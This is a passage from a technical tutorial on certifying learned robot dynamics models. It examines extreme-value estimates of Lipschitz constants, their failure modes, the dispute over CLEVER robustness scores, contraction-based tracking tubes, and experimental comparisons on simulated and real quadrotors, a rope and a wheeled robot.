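A safety argument usually needs several constants, and it fails if any one of them is too low. The 2020 method uses three Lipschitz constants, one for the error and one for each of the two parts of the learned model, which determine how well the feedback can correct deviations. If the engineer estimates each constant from its own independent samples with confidence ρ, the probability that all three are high enough is ρ³, or about 0.93 when ρ = 0.975. The 2022 method uses five constants at 0.99 each, so the probability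 is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

The overall confidence depends little on whether the samples are independent. Even if they overlap, the overall risk of failure is at most the sum of the individual risks, so the overall confidence is at least 1 − 3 × 0.025 = 0.925 in the first case and 1 − 5 × 0.01 = 0.95 in the second. Reaching 99 per cent overall with five constants would require 99.8 per cent confidence in each, which would increase every margin by about a quarter.

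The search for a trusted domain also lowers confidence in the estimate of L. The procedure in the previous section estimates L for one radius after another and stops when the radius exceeds ε. An estimate that happens to be too low also makes ε too low, so the search is more likely to stop there. The same selection effect makes a planner's chosen plan look better than it is. After five rounds at ρ = 0.975, the confidence that the accepted L is high enough could be as low as 1 − 5 × 0.025, or 87.5 per cent. The engineer can avoid this loss by re-estimating L on the accepted domain from new samples and rejecting the domain if it no longer meets the conditions.

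The resulting 93 or 95 per cent is the confidence that the estimates are high enough, not the share of robot runs that stay within the bound. Suppose that 100 engineers carried out the whole procedure on the same robot, each with new samples. If the method's assumptions hold, about 93 of them would obtain three constants that are all high enough. Their bounds would hold for every plan in the trusted domain, regardless of the plan's length or how often the robot repeats it. The other seven or so would have at least one constant that is too low. With their plans, the robot might still never exceed the bound, or it might exceed it every time it passes a certain place.

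The confidence therefore does not fall with repeated use, as Knuth and colleagues point out in both papers. A long record of safe runs also does not raise the 93 per cent by much if the runs all passed through the same easy parts of the domain.

The probability ρ is an approximation because, according to the 2020 paper, it is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. The theorem does not determine how far the true confidence is from the stated one for batches of 20 pairs, or even 1,000.

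## Checking an extreme-value estimate, and the ways it fails

An extreme-value estimate of L can be far too low even when the distribution fits well and the margin is small. Most of the causes can't be detected from the fit, so an engineer has to check for them in other ways.

### Regions without samples

In the running example, samples from [−1, 1] give an L that is too low for a robot that travels to x = 3. The fit test cannot detect this, because every sample comes from the region where that L is correct.

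*Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2019) explicitly assumes the necessary condition, that the unknown function reaches its maximum steepness somewhere within the range spanned by the data. For the paper's example, 1.5·sin q, data on both sides of zero are enough, because the function is steepest at zero. But to verify the condition for an unknown function, an engineer would have to know where it is steepest.

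Coverage is easier to check. In 2022, Knuth and colleagues built the trusted domain for their palm-sized quadrotor from balls of radius 1.5 around the training states and 0.1 around the training controls. They chose these radii so that 90% of the validation points fell inside the balls. But the estimate requires validation points in every part of the balls, which this choice does not ensure. All 10,800 validation points came from recorded flights, so much of that volume probably contained none.

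### Spikes too rare to find

Samples spread over the whole domain can still miss the region where the error is steepest. Suppose the error is steep only in a region that fills 0.01 per cent of the domain. The chance that 1,000 independent draws all miss this region is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. All the batch maxima then come from the rest of the domain, and the fit test passes as it would without the steep region. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one lands in the region.

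A region that fills a small share of the volume can still be wide in every variable. In twelve dimensions, a box that spans 46 per cent of every variable's range fills 0.01 per cent of the volume. If the box spans a quarter of every range, a million draws, the number Knuth and colleagues used for their first quadrotor, have a 94 per cent chance of missing it.

Sampling a point on a narrow bump in the error may not help much either, because a slope between two random points averages over the distance between them. For example, a bump on the interval [0, 1] that is 0.01 high and 0.0001 wide has sides with a slope of 200, but pairing a point on its tip with one 0.3 away changes the measured slope by only about 0.03. To measure a slope near 200, both points must land on the bump, which happens for roughly one pair in a hundred million. Missing this bump does limited damage because it raises the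 error by at most 0.01, but missing a tall spike is dangerous.

Likely sources of spikes in robots include static friction near zero speed, a joint reaching its stop and a foot touching the ground. An engineer who knows the machine can sample these conditions deliberately. *Stochastic Sample Approximations* (2025) uses non-uniform sampling to estimate how sharply a function varies locally. However, targeted sampling helps only if the engineer targets the right conditions.

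### The dispute over CLEVER

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which nearly all the steepness hides from random samples. CLEVER, the robustness score for image classifiers from the previous section, estimates L from gradients at random points. Goodfellow took a network that small changes to an image can easily fool and put a staircase function in front of it:

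h(x) = ⌈cx⌉/c

Suppose we round each of a network's inputs up to the next of c levels per unit. With 255 levels, the network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random points almost never land on a jump, so the gradients CLEVER samples are almost always zero, and it rates the network as highly robust.

CLEVER's theory excludes staircase functions because they have no finite Lipschitz constant. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which makes the constant finite. The narrower the ramps, the smaller the chance that any sample lands on one. With 150,528 inputs and the 512,000 gradient samples of the original procedure, the ramps would have to be about a trillionth of a step wide for a 90% chance that no sample lands on one, which makes the function extreme but still allowed by the theory.

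Goodfellow objected more broadly that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Computer rounding turns every non-constant function into a step function, and the gradients of saturated units can round to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when gradients round to zero, so a user with a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they designed the score for people who can see inside the network. These people can compute gradients as if the staircase passed its input through unchanged, which is approximately true. They added that they compute gradients by automatic differentiation, which avoids the numerical problems of dividing tiny differences, and that they take them before the final layer, which saturates.

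They tested the remedy on a 121-layer classifier and 100 images. For changes towards the second most likely class, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with colours reduced from eight bits to three, and 0.115 with JPEG compression. An attack on the same images needed changes averaging 0.206. The scores would have risen sharply if the hidden gradients had still distorted the CLEVER scores, but they fell slightly.

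This answers the staircase example but not the complaint about silent failure. Goodfellow had already allowed that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it. For learned dynamics, the remedy is only partly available, because an engineer can see inside the model g but can only run the true system f and record what it does. Weng and colleagues explicitly distinguish that situation from their intended use.

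Slopes between pairs of points give some protection that gradients do not. On a staircase-shaped function, the slope between two points on different steps reflects the overall rise, so ramps that the samples miss add at most about one step's height to the error.

Weng and colleagues also included a useful check in the original CLEVER paper. If an attack fools the network with a change of a given size, any score above that size must be wrong. The equivalent check for learned dynamics is to search for steep slopes with an optimiser. Finding one slope above the reported L refutes it, but failing to find one proves little.

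### Finite batches and the fit test

The extreme-value theorem describes infinitely large batches. Whether batches of 100 or 1,000 are large enough depends on how the slopes thin out just below L, where the data are scarcest. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the fitted and observed distributions over their whole range, but is not very sensitive at the ends.

A fit can pass the test and still have the wrong endpoint. Two reverse Weibull distributions with shapes β = 10 and β = 17.5, scaled to the same mean and standard deviation, have distribution functions that differ by at most about 0.011, but their endpoints lie 8.3 and 14.2 standard deviations above the mean. With n maxima, the test at the 5 per cent level rejects a fit when the largest gap between the empirical and fitted distribution functions exceeds about 1.36/√n. This threshold is 0.19 for 50 maxima and reaches 0.011 at about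 15,000.

In practice the test is even more lenient, because the engineer has fitted the curve to the same maxima that the test uses, which brings the two closer together and inflates the p-value. The published p-values of 0.37 to 0.58 are therefore weak evidence that the endpoints are right. The test is also insensitive to outliers. If one batch in 50 includes a spike, the observed distribution shifts by only 0.02, so the largest few maxima are worth checking separately.

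Refitting with different batch sizes is more informative. If the estimated endpoint keeps rising as the batches grow, the smaller batches were too small for the extreme-value limit to hold. The sizes should differ by about a factor of ten, since the endpoint may change slowly.

### Low and high dimensions

How fast the largest sample approaches the true maximum depends on the number of dimensions. Consider a quantity measured at single points, such as the model error itself, and suppose that it has a smooth peak of height γ at a point z* inside a d-dimensional domain. Near the peak it falls off quadratically:

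value at z ≈ γ − c‖z − z*‖²

The value is within s of γ when z lies within √(s/c) of z*. The volume of that ball is proportional to s^(d/2), and so is the probability that a random draw lands in it. The shape parameter is therefore β = d/2. Among N draws, the best one comes within s of the peak once N·s^(d/2) is around 1, so the shortfall is of order N^(−2/d). Leaving out constants that depend on the curvature and the size of the domain, this gives:

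| Dimensions d | Shape β | Shortfall, 10,000 samples | Shortfall, 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 12 | 6 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

In two dimensions, the largest observation is very close to the true maximum. In 24 dimensions, collecting a hundred times as much data closes less than a third of the gap between the two, and the fit has to extrapolate the rest. The maximum slope between pairs of points is even harder to estimate, with β = 17.5 in twelve dimensions.

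A cleverer search would not escape this growth. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz studied how many evaluations it takes to find the maximum of a Lipschitz function f to accuracy ε and also certify that accuracy. The best possible number is nearly proportional to

∫ dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)ᵈ

For a smooth peak, this integral grows like ε^(−d/2), the same rate as for random sampling. Extreme value theory avoids this growth only by assuming that the tail continues in the fitted form.

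In low dimensions, the margin of 1.96 standard errors can be wrong because it assumes that the error in the fitted endpoint is approximately normal. The statistician Richard Smith showed in 1985 that the usual theory of maximum likelihood justifies this assumption for an endpoint only when β is above 2. When β is between 1 and 2, the estimate approaches the true endpoint unusually fast as the sample grows, but its errors are not normal, so 1.96 standard errors no longer correspond to 97.5 per cent. When β is below 1, the likelihood increases without limit as the endpoint approaches the largest observation, so a fit may return a value close to that observation.

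The usual standard error has no theoretical basis when β ≤ 2, which is the case for a smooth interior peak in up to four dimensions. The running example, with β = 2, is on the boundary and is not covered either. In software that reports ξ, the equivalent condition is ξ ≤ −0.5, since β = −1/ξ. The shortfall is small in such cases, so the practical remedy is to take more samples rather than rely on the formula for the margin.

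### Noisy measurements

Measurement noise makes the slope method unusable. If each reading may be off by 0.01, two readings at points 0.001 apart can differ by 0.02 through noise alone, which gives a slope of 20. The slope that noise can produce grows without limit as the points get closer together.

The fitted shape parameter ξ reveals this problem. In n dimensions, the chance that two evenly spread points lie within a distance t of each other is proportional to tⁿ. A slope above w requires a distance below some constant divided by w, so its probability falls off like w⁻ⁿ, which is a Fréchet tail with ξ = 1/n and no endpoint.

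This explains the positive shape parameters that Knuth and colleagues found on all three of their noisy robots in 2022. The Jackal, a small wheeled robot, has five state variables and two controls, so the argument predicts 1/7, or 0.14, close to the fitted 0.16. The values for the simulated and the real quadrotor, 0.62 and 0.33, are well above what their dimensions suggest, perhaps because those samples contained more close pairs than evenly spread points would.

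Their repair, from the previous section, replaces the Lipschitz constant with a learned upper limit w(x, u) plus a constant φ. The network predicts a separate limit for each state variable, and its loss penalises it wherever a recorded error exceeds w. What remains is the excess

Z = maxₖ ( |f(x, u) − g(x, u)|ₖ − wₖ(x, u) )

at validation points, where k runs over the state variables and f now returns a noisy rate of change. With φ as the extreme-value estimate of the largest Z plus its margin, the bound is

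|f(x, u) − g(x, u)| ≤ w(x, u) + φ

for every state variable and everywhere in the domain, with a chosen confidence.

| System | Validation points | φ, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated quadrotor, ten state variables | 100,000 | 0.0075 |
| Real quadrotor, six state variables | 10,800 | 0.0178 |
| Jackal, five state variables | about 3,300 | 0.000204 |

In the simulation, the added noise was as large as 0.07 in some state variables, so φ is a small correction to what w had already learned. About 1,100 of the Jackal's validation points come from a patch of artificial rough ground. The dynamics model had never been trained on that patch, and w had to learn how much larger the error was there.

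The repair also makes estimation easier. Each value of Z needs one measurement instead of two, and if w follows the true limit closely, the excess is about the same everywhere. Many samples then fall close to the maximum, so the fit extrapolates less.

An extreme-value estimate still can't detect an error spike that no validation point hits, and it applies only inside the sampled domain. It also requires bounded noise. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so no finite φ would be valid, but a fit to a limited sample might still produce one. A fitted ξ close to zero would be a reason to doubt the estimate.

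### Why data alone give no upper bound

Better statistics cannot remove the need for assumptions. Suppose a method takes N random samples of any function and returns a number that is at least the function's Lipschitz constant L with 95 per cent probability. For a function that is zero everywhere, choose K large enough that the method returns less than K in 99 per cent of cases. Now add a smooth bump whose maximum slope is K, narrow enough that all N samples miss it with 99 per cent probability. When they miss it, the data are the same as for the zero function. The method therefore returns less than K at least 98 per cent of the time, although L is now K. This contradicts the 95 per cent guarantee, so no such method exists, and the same argument rules out any useful confidence level.

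The extreme-value theorem still holds despite the bump. If batches were large enough to hit the bump regularly, their maxima would follow a reverse Weibull distribution with the correct endpoint. The estimate fails because it assumes batches that large, and the engineer's are smaller.

In *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, Keslin (2026) notes that one cannot estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant unless every possible input has been sampled. Despite the title, Keslin constructs a lower confidence bound for noisy simulations, defined as the smallest λ for which some function with Lipschitz constant λ is statistically compatible with the data. This bound exceeds the true constant with probability at most α, and it converges to the true constant as the number of sampled inputs grows.

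Raising α does not guarantee that this estimate is an upper bound, although Keslin suggests that a large α would make it one "in some sense". It only relaxes a limit on how often the estimate is too high. Even in the extreme case, the estimate only reaches the steepest slope between the sample averages, so it misses any spike between the sampled inputs.

### What added assumptions buy

A limit on curvature is one assumption that does give an upper bound. In the running example, the second derivative of f − g is −0.1·sin x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. Suppose an engineer knew this limit from physics. The slope of the error at x = 1 is 0.046, so it can be at most 0.246 at x = 3, and the error there is at most

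0.0159 + 0.046 × 2 + ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.308

The true error is 0.286. This bound is valid outside the data and tighter than the 0.414 that follows from the exact Lipschitz constant on [−3, 3]. The engineer now has to bound the curvature instead of the slope, which helps only if more is known about the curvature from physics.

Chakrabarty and colleagues assume that the function has a continuous second derivative, but not that its size is known. They compute the slopes between all pairs of data points, smooth them into a continuous density, and take as their estimate the largest slope at which this density exceeds a small threshold. Smoothing spreads the density past the steepest observed slope, so the estimate usually exceeds that slope. In 100 runs on each of five one-dimensional functions, with 100 or 500 points, every estimate was above the true constant. With 100 points and the looser threshold,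 the average excess was between 2 and 7 per cent.

Their theorem shows only that some sampled slope probably comes close to L, and that this becomes more likely as points are added. The number of points needed to guarantee a given closeness δ grows like δ^−(2n−1) in n dimensions, with constants that depend on the unknown function. The theorem does not prove that the smoothed estimate ends up above L, which was only observed on five easy functions.

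Such observations may not hold for other functions, because failure rates can differ greatly between functions. Fiedler and colleagues tested the common two-standard-deviation bound for Gaussian processes on 100 random functions, with 10,000 datasets for each. On average, the bound failed at one or more inputs in 27 per cent of a function's datasets, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points across functions. It must have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for many others, so a benchmark with only a few functions could have made it look safe.

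*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) rounds upwards instead. It fixes a grid of candidate constants in advance, such as 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and so on, and picks the smallest one that no observed slope exceeds. On [−1, 1] in the running example, L is 0.046, so the method picks 0.08, a valid bound, as soon as one observed slope exceeds 0.04. About one random pair in 200 has a slope that steep, so 1,000 pairs almost certainly include one. The method reaches a valid constant after finitely many samples, but the engineer can't tell when, because that depends on how rare the steep slopes are.

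Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, derive lower limits on how many samples any method needs to estimate a Lipschitz constant, with and without noise. Their own estimator, based on least-squares regression, matches these limits without noise and with Gaussian noise. Because regression uses many points at once, it can average out noise that would dominate the slope between two points. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, notes that few earlier methods had convergence guarantees. An engineer could add a method's guaranteed error bound to its estimate to get an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but only if the function meets the method's assumptions and the constants in those assumptions are known.

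Guarantees of this kind are easy to overstate. Jin, Khajenejad and Yong (2020), in *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction*, estimate the Lipschitz constant by correcting each slope for bounded noise and keeping the steepest. They cite a result that, with (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples and confidence 1 − δ, less than a share ε of new slopes will exceed the estimate. They conclude that the estimate is probably close to the true constant. But as with the largest held-out error, the result does not limit how far a new slope may exceed the estimate.

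### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who has to approve a bound based on extreme values could ask:

- **Where did the samples come from?** They should reach every part of the trusted domain, including the controls that feedback may add, and they should be new samples drawn after the domain was fixed.
- **What could cause a spike?** Contacts, joint limits, friction near standstill and switches in the controller each need samples of their own or a physical argument.
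- **What is the fitted ξ, with its uncertainty?** A value of zero or more means that there is no finite endpoint. Just below zero, the endpoint is poorly determined, and at −0.5 or below, the usual standard error does not apply.
- **Does the endpoint stay put** when the batches become ten times as large?
- **How far apart are the steepest pairs?** If they are nearly all among the closest pairs, the slopes probably measure noise.
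- **Has anyone tried to break the estimate?** An optimiser should have searched for a steeper slope, starting from the steepest pairs already found.
- **What would a 50 per cent larger L do to the plan?** If the robot would then hit something, the decision depends on an accuracy that the fit test cannot confirm.

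## Planning with the bound: tracking tubes and a test of mean, maximum and extreme-value bounds

An error bound limits how wrong the model is at one moment, but planning requires a limit on how far the robot may stray from its path. A *tracking tube* is the region around a planned path that the real system should stay inside while it follows the plan. If no obstacle touches the tube, the robot will not hit one. The tube's radius is the farthest the robot should stray, and it depends on the error bound and on how strongly the feedback controller pulls the robot back.

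### Returning to the plan in one step

The simplest tube has the same radius everywhere. In 2020, Knuth and colleagues obtained one with a controller that aims to be back on the plan after a single step. Their learned model is linear in the control:

g(x, u) = g₀(x) + g₁(x)·u

Suppose the plan puts the robot at xₖ at step k, but it is really at x̃ₖ, at most ε away. The controller looks for the control ũₖ that solves

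g₀(x̃ₖ) + g₁(x̃ₖ)·ũₖ = xₖ₊₁

According to the model, this control brings the robot exactly to the next planned state. The model is wrong by at most ε, so the robot arrives within ε of that state. The same holds at each later step, so errors don't accumulate and the tube's radius stays at ε however long the plan is.

The equation has a solution for every target only if the system has at least as many controls as states. An arm that takes a velocity command for each joint meets this condition, but a car does not, because it has only two controls for its position, heading and speed.

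The solution also has to respect the control limits, and the planner must check this before anyone knows x̃ₖ. It uses a limit on the correction that holds for every state within ε of the plan:

‖ũₖ − uₖ‖ ≤ G·ε·(L₁‖uₖ‖ + L₀) / (1 − G·L₁·ε)

Here L₀ and L₁ are the Lipschitz constants of g₀ and g₁, and G measures how much control it takes to move the state by one unit. If the denominator is zero or negative, there may be no solution, so the planner rejects the step.

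In the quadrotor simulation, a control of 1 moves the state by about 0.1 per step, so undoing a worst-case deviation of ε = 0.134 takes a correction of about 1.3. The training controls ranged only from −1 to 1, so this correction could require a control outside that range. The deviations that occurred were less than a tenth of ε.

The error bound ε holds only inside the trusted domain, which covers controls as well as states, so a control outside the data is a problem for the proof as well as for the motors. The 2020 planner keeps each planned state and control at least ε from the domain's edge. This margin leaves room for the deviation in the state, but not for the correction to the control. In 2021, Chou and colleagues left room for both. The one-page *Correction to “Planning With Learned Dynamics”* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2022) is also worth reading before using the one-step law.

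### Contraction

Chou and colleagues removed the requirement that a system have as many controls as state variables. Their three test systems have two controls each, but the car has four state variables, the planar quadrotor six and the rope 22. Such systems cannot return to a plan in one step. A car that is too far to the left has to turn right, away from its planned heading, so its deviation in heading grows before its deviation in position can shrink.

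Contraction theory deals with this by giving some combinations of deviations more weight than others. A *contraction metric* M assigns a positive definite matrix to each state, and the length of a small deviation δ becomes √(δᵀMδ). With suitable weights and a suitable controller, the weighted distance between robot and plan shrinks from the start, and after time t it is at most e^(−λt) times its initial value. For both the car and the quadrotor, λ was 0.09 per second. At that rate, the distance takes 7.7 seconds to halve.

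M is a neural network that the team trained after the dynamics model. For the car and the quadrotor, M also determines the controller, which solves a small optimisation problem while the robot moves. For the rope, the team trained a second network as the controller.

A trained metric, like a trained model, may fail between the training points. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, points out that a small training loss on sampled states does not establish contraction throughout a domain. Chou and colleagues checked the contraction condition with the same extreme-value method they used for L, so that check has the same weaknesses. Stricter methods exist for small systems. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) presents formally verified metrics for a pendulum with a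 neural-network controller, and Preciado certifies metrics in up to three dimensions with rigorous bounds on rounding error.

Preciado adds that two trajectories are sure to approach each other only if the path connecting them also stays in the verified region as it moves. In the 2021 method, the whole cross-section of the tube lies inside one ball of the trusted domain, so straight connecting lines stay inside. But the shortest path under a varying metric can curve outwards, and the planner does not check for that.

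### The radius of the tube

While the feedback shrinks the deviation, the model error keeps pushing the robot away from the plan. Let R be the weighted distance between robot and plan, and let the model error, here an error in the predicted rate of change, be at most d. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M anywhere in the domain. Then

dR/dt ≤ −λR + √λ_max·d

The two terms balance at R = √λ_max·d/λ. Dividing by √λ_min converts this into ordinary distance, so the radius of a tube that starts at zero tends to

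√(λ_max/λ_min)·d/λ

For the quadrotor, the printed values are λ = 0.09, λ_max = 4.786 and λ_min = 0.0909, which give a tube radius of about 81d. An error of d = 0.01 gives a radius of 0.81, and the trusted domain is made of balls of radius 1. The correction to the control, which can be up to 1.96 times the deviation, must also fit inside the ball. With both included, a long plan fits only if d is below about 0.004, even if the plan passes exactly through the data point at the centre.

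Most of the factor of 81 comes from the slow rate, since 1/λ is 11. The other factor, 7.3, comes from converting between weighted and ordinary distance in the worst case. The bound would be even larger without feedback. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021), a tutorial, notes that the error bound for a learned planner without such a controller grows exponentially with time.

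### Why a distance-dependent bound weakens the feedback

Chou and colleagues replace the single d with the pointwise bound. The planner can evaluate this bound on the planned path, but the error that matters is the one at the robot's actual state and control. If the robot is a distance q from the plan and the controller's correction is at most δᵤ·q, the error there is at most

d* + L(1 + δᵤ)·q

where d* is the bound on the planned path. A robot that strays farther may therefore meet larger errors, which push it farther still. Substituting this into the equation for the tube leaves d* as the constant push and reduces the contraction rate to

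λ_eff = λ − L(1 + δᵤ)·√(λ_max/λ_min)

For the car, with L = 0.006 and δᵤ = 1.01, the effective rate is 0.029 instead of 0.09. The tube's radius tends to 177d*, compared with 56d for a constant error, so the tube can still be narrower if d* is less than about a third of the uniform bound d.

For the quadrotor, L = 0.007 and the effective rate is −0.06, so the tube keeps growing. Its radius is about 100d* after 10 seconds and 620d* after 30. The corrections to the control make the rate negative; without the δᵤ term it would be +0.04. Chou and colleagues warn that a large model error can make the rate negative and restrict the planner to short plans. They train the metric to keep the rate as high as possible, but with the quadrotor's printed constants, even an L below 0.01 can make it negative.

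The rope's controller has a fixed limit of 0.249 on its correction, so its effective rate stays positive, at 0.02. But the planner always has to reserve this amount, which is about half of the trusted domain's radius of 0.5.

*Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026) assumes that the error lies in a fixed bounded set, as the uniform bound does. In *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds* (2026), the bound is proportional to the size of the planned state and control, so it goes to zero as both do. That suits a system that settles at one point better than a robot that has to cross a room. The 2022 method of Knuth and colleagues uses the learned limit w + φ in place of a Lipschitz bound on the error. It needs a similar reduction in the rate because w varies from place to place,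 but for the wheeled Jackal robot the rate fell only from 0.33 to about 0.25.

### What the planner checks

All three methods grow a tree of predicted states from the start. To extend a branch, the 2021 planner picks a random control, holds it for a random time, predicts the motion with the model and computes the tube along the way. The tube starts with the radius it had reached at the end of the branch, so two branches that lead to the same place can have tubes of different widths. The planner keeps an extension only if three conditions hold:

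- **The tube stays inside the trusted domain.** The planned state and control must lie within r − q − u_fb of a data point, where r is the radius of the domain's balls, q the tube's radius and u_fb the largest correction.
- **The tube is clear of obstacles.** A ball of radius q around each planned state must not touch one.
- **The controls stay within their limits** even after the largest correction. The 2020 and 2022 planners check this separately. In 2021 the first condition does most of this work, because it keeps the controls close to those in the data.

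The error bound holds only inside the domain, and the safety argument uses that bound to show that the robot stays inside. The argument avoids circularity because the robot starts inside the domain and moves continuously. It would have to leave the tube before it could leave the domain, but the bound is still valid up to that moment and guarantees that the robot stays in the tube.

The checks also affect which plans the planner finds. Tubes grow slowly where the model fits well, so the planner keeps branches there longer, which works against model exploitation.

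### The 2021 comparison

Chou and colleagues tested five planners, which differ in the error bound behind the tube and in whether the plan has to stay in the trusted domain. The mean and maximum are those of the training errors. The Lipschitz bound is the pointwise bound with L estimated by extreme value theory. All starts and goals lay in the domain. The table counts the trials in which the robot left its tube:

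| Error bound | Stays in domain? | Car | Quadrotor | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | 6 of 50 | 14 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| Maximum | yes | 0 of 31, no plan in 19 | no plan in all 65 | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum | no | 48 of 50 | 32 of 65 | 10 of 10 |
| Lipschitz | no | 43 of 50 | 65 of 65 | 9 of 10 |
| Lipschitz (full method) | yes | 0 of 50 | 0 of 65 | 0 of 10 |

**The mean inside the domain** gave tubes that were too thin. Its quadrotor plans were almost as easy to follow as those of the full method, with an average deviation of 0.0052 compared with 0.0046, but the quadrotor left its tube in more than a fifth of the trials. It probably stayed inside in the other trials because the tube formula is cautious in other ways, assuming that the error always acts in the worst direction and that the metric is always at its least favourable.

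**The maximum error inside the domain** was too large a bound for the quadrotor. A few badly fitted points among 245,000 determined the bound for every plan, and none of the resulting tubes fit in the domain. The car had the same problem in 19 trials, but it stayed inside its tube in the 31 trials that produced a plan.

In the comparison, the rope task is the clearest experimental case of the maximum bound failing close to the data. The task was to drag a simulated rope of ten elastic links by its head until its tail reached a target. The training data were 41,000 points in a 24-dimensional space, drawn from three demonstrations and small variations on them. The error between those points exceeded the largest error at any of them, so the bound was too small. In six of the ten trials the rope left its tube, even though the plan never left the trusted domain.

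When the mean or maximum bound failed on the rope, the learned controller could destabilise the rope by applying large inputs to bring it back into the domain. The average deviations of 18.7 for the mean and 17.5 for the maximum make this look more typical than it was, because a single trial accounts for about 90 per cent of each.

**The maximum bound outside the domain** did not keep the planner near the data, because it assumes the same error everywhere. In one rope task, the head started at the origin and the tail had to end within 0.15 of a point three units away, beyond a narrow passage. The planner found a route far from the data that the model predicted would work, but no real rope could follow it. The rope became unstable as soon as execution began. The full method used demonstrations as a guide, stayed close to them and reached the goal.

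**The Lipschitz bound outside the domain** grows with distance from the data, but too slowly, because the Lipschitz constant L is valid only inside the domain. On the same rope task, the bound kept the planner close to the data in the passage, because the tube around an unrealistic plan like the previous one would have grown too wide to fit through. Beyond the passage there was more space, so the plan drifted out of the domain and the rope could not follow it.

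On the quadrotor, the Lipschitz bound outside the domain led to 65 violations, compared with 32 for the maximum. One likely reason is that the maximum gives a very wide tube, which is harder to leave. The robots also strayed farther with the Lipschitz bound, an average of 0.41 compared with 0.14 for the maximum.

The comparison partly separates the effects of the bound and the domain. With the Lipschitz bound unchanged, removing the domain raised the car's violations from 0 to 43 and the quadrotor's from 0 to 65. Replacing the Lipschitz bound with the mean while staying in the domain raised them only to 6 and 14. Staying near the data therefore mattered more than the choice of bound for these two systems, while both were essential for the rope.

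The violations outside the domain can't be attributed to the error bound alone, though, because nobody had checked that the controller contracts there, and the feedback may have failed too.

The full method also followed its car plans more accurately, with an average deviation of 0.008 against about 0.02 for the mean and maximum bounds inside the domain. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the pointwise bound, which steers the search towards places with small errors. A uniform bound would not guide the search this way even if it were valid.

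### Tests against a planner with no bound

In the 2020 experiments, Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with one that ignored the trusted domain and did not check whether the feedback could work. They gave this second planner an advantage by running it with two models, one of them trained on extra data, and counting only the smaller error. The table shows the largest deviation from the plan in any run with feedback:

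| System | Runs with the bound | Tube radius ε | Largest deviation with the bound | Largest deviation without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test system | 70 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 0.134 | 0.008 or 0.011 | 153 |
| Seven-joint arm | 25 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |
| Seven-joint arm, with obstacles | 20 | 0.111 | 0.107 | not given |

The quadrotor has two values because the paper's table gives 0.008 and its text gives 0.011. Both are less than a tenth of ε, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

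Under the one-step law, the model predicts that the robot will return exactly to the plan, so each deviation equals the model error at that step. The largest deviation is the largest model error the robot encountered. For the quadrotor, the bound was at least 12 times as large as it needed to be on the plans tested. For the two-dimensional system and the arm with obstacles, the errors reached 93 and 96 per cent of the bound, so a bound 10 per cent lower would have failed on both. An engineer could not have known beforehand which systems could tolerate a lower bound.

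With the bound, there were no collisions in 500 quadrotor plans among obstacles or in the 20 arm plans around a table. Without it, the quadrotor hit an obstacle and the arm hit the table in the examples shown. The arm's collision check tested random configurations within ε of the plan, so it could have missed one that touched the table.

Restricting the search to areas near the data also saved time in two of the three systems. Quadrotor plans took 100 seconds on average, compared with 15 minutes for the unrestricted planner. For the arm, the unrestricted planner was faster, taking 0.17 seconds instead of 1.55. Knuth and colleagues suspect that it was exploiting errors in the model to reach the goal more quickly.

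The second planner lacked both the domain and the feedback check, so this experiment cannot show which of them prevented the failures. It also did not test the mean or maximum error bounds, which the 2021 comparison added.

### Tests on real robots

The 2021 Lipschitz bound becomes infinite when dynamics are noisy, as they are on real robots, so the 2022 tests used w + φ instead. Knuth and colleagues first made 20 plans for a simulated ten-state quadrotor and flew each plan five times. The average deviation was 0.021 and the largest was 0.052. Without a tube or a trusted domain, the quadrotor diverged, and its average deviation was more than 5,000.

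The first real robot was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor that flew among obstacles. Its learned model was linear and fitted to 5,700 data points. Because the model is linear, the contraction condition is the same at every state, so one calculation establishes it everywhere without a statistical check. The contraction rate was 2.0, more than 20 times that of the quadrotor in the 2021 simulation.

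The team flew 20 plans three times each. The deviation averaged 0.066 and never exceeded 0.121, and the drone stayed inside its tube on every flight. On every flight planned without the bound, the drone strayed more than 0.2 from its planned position along some axis, triggering an automatic safety stop that ended the flight.

The Jackal drove on cement among three barrels, near a patch of rough ground where w had learned to predict larger errors. The tubes became so wide on the patch that the planner's tree stopped growing there, and no plan crossed it. The robot followed eight plans three times each, with an average deviation of 0.193, and hit nothing. With plans made without the bound, the average deviation was 0.512 and the largest was 1.514.

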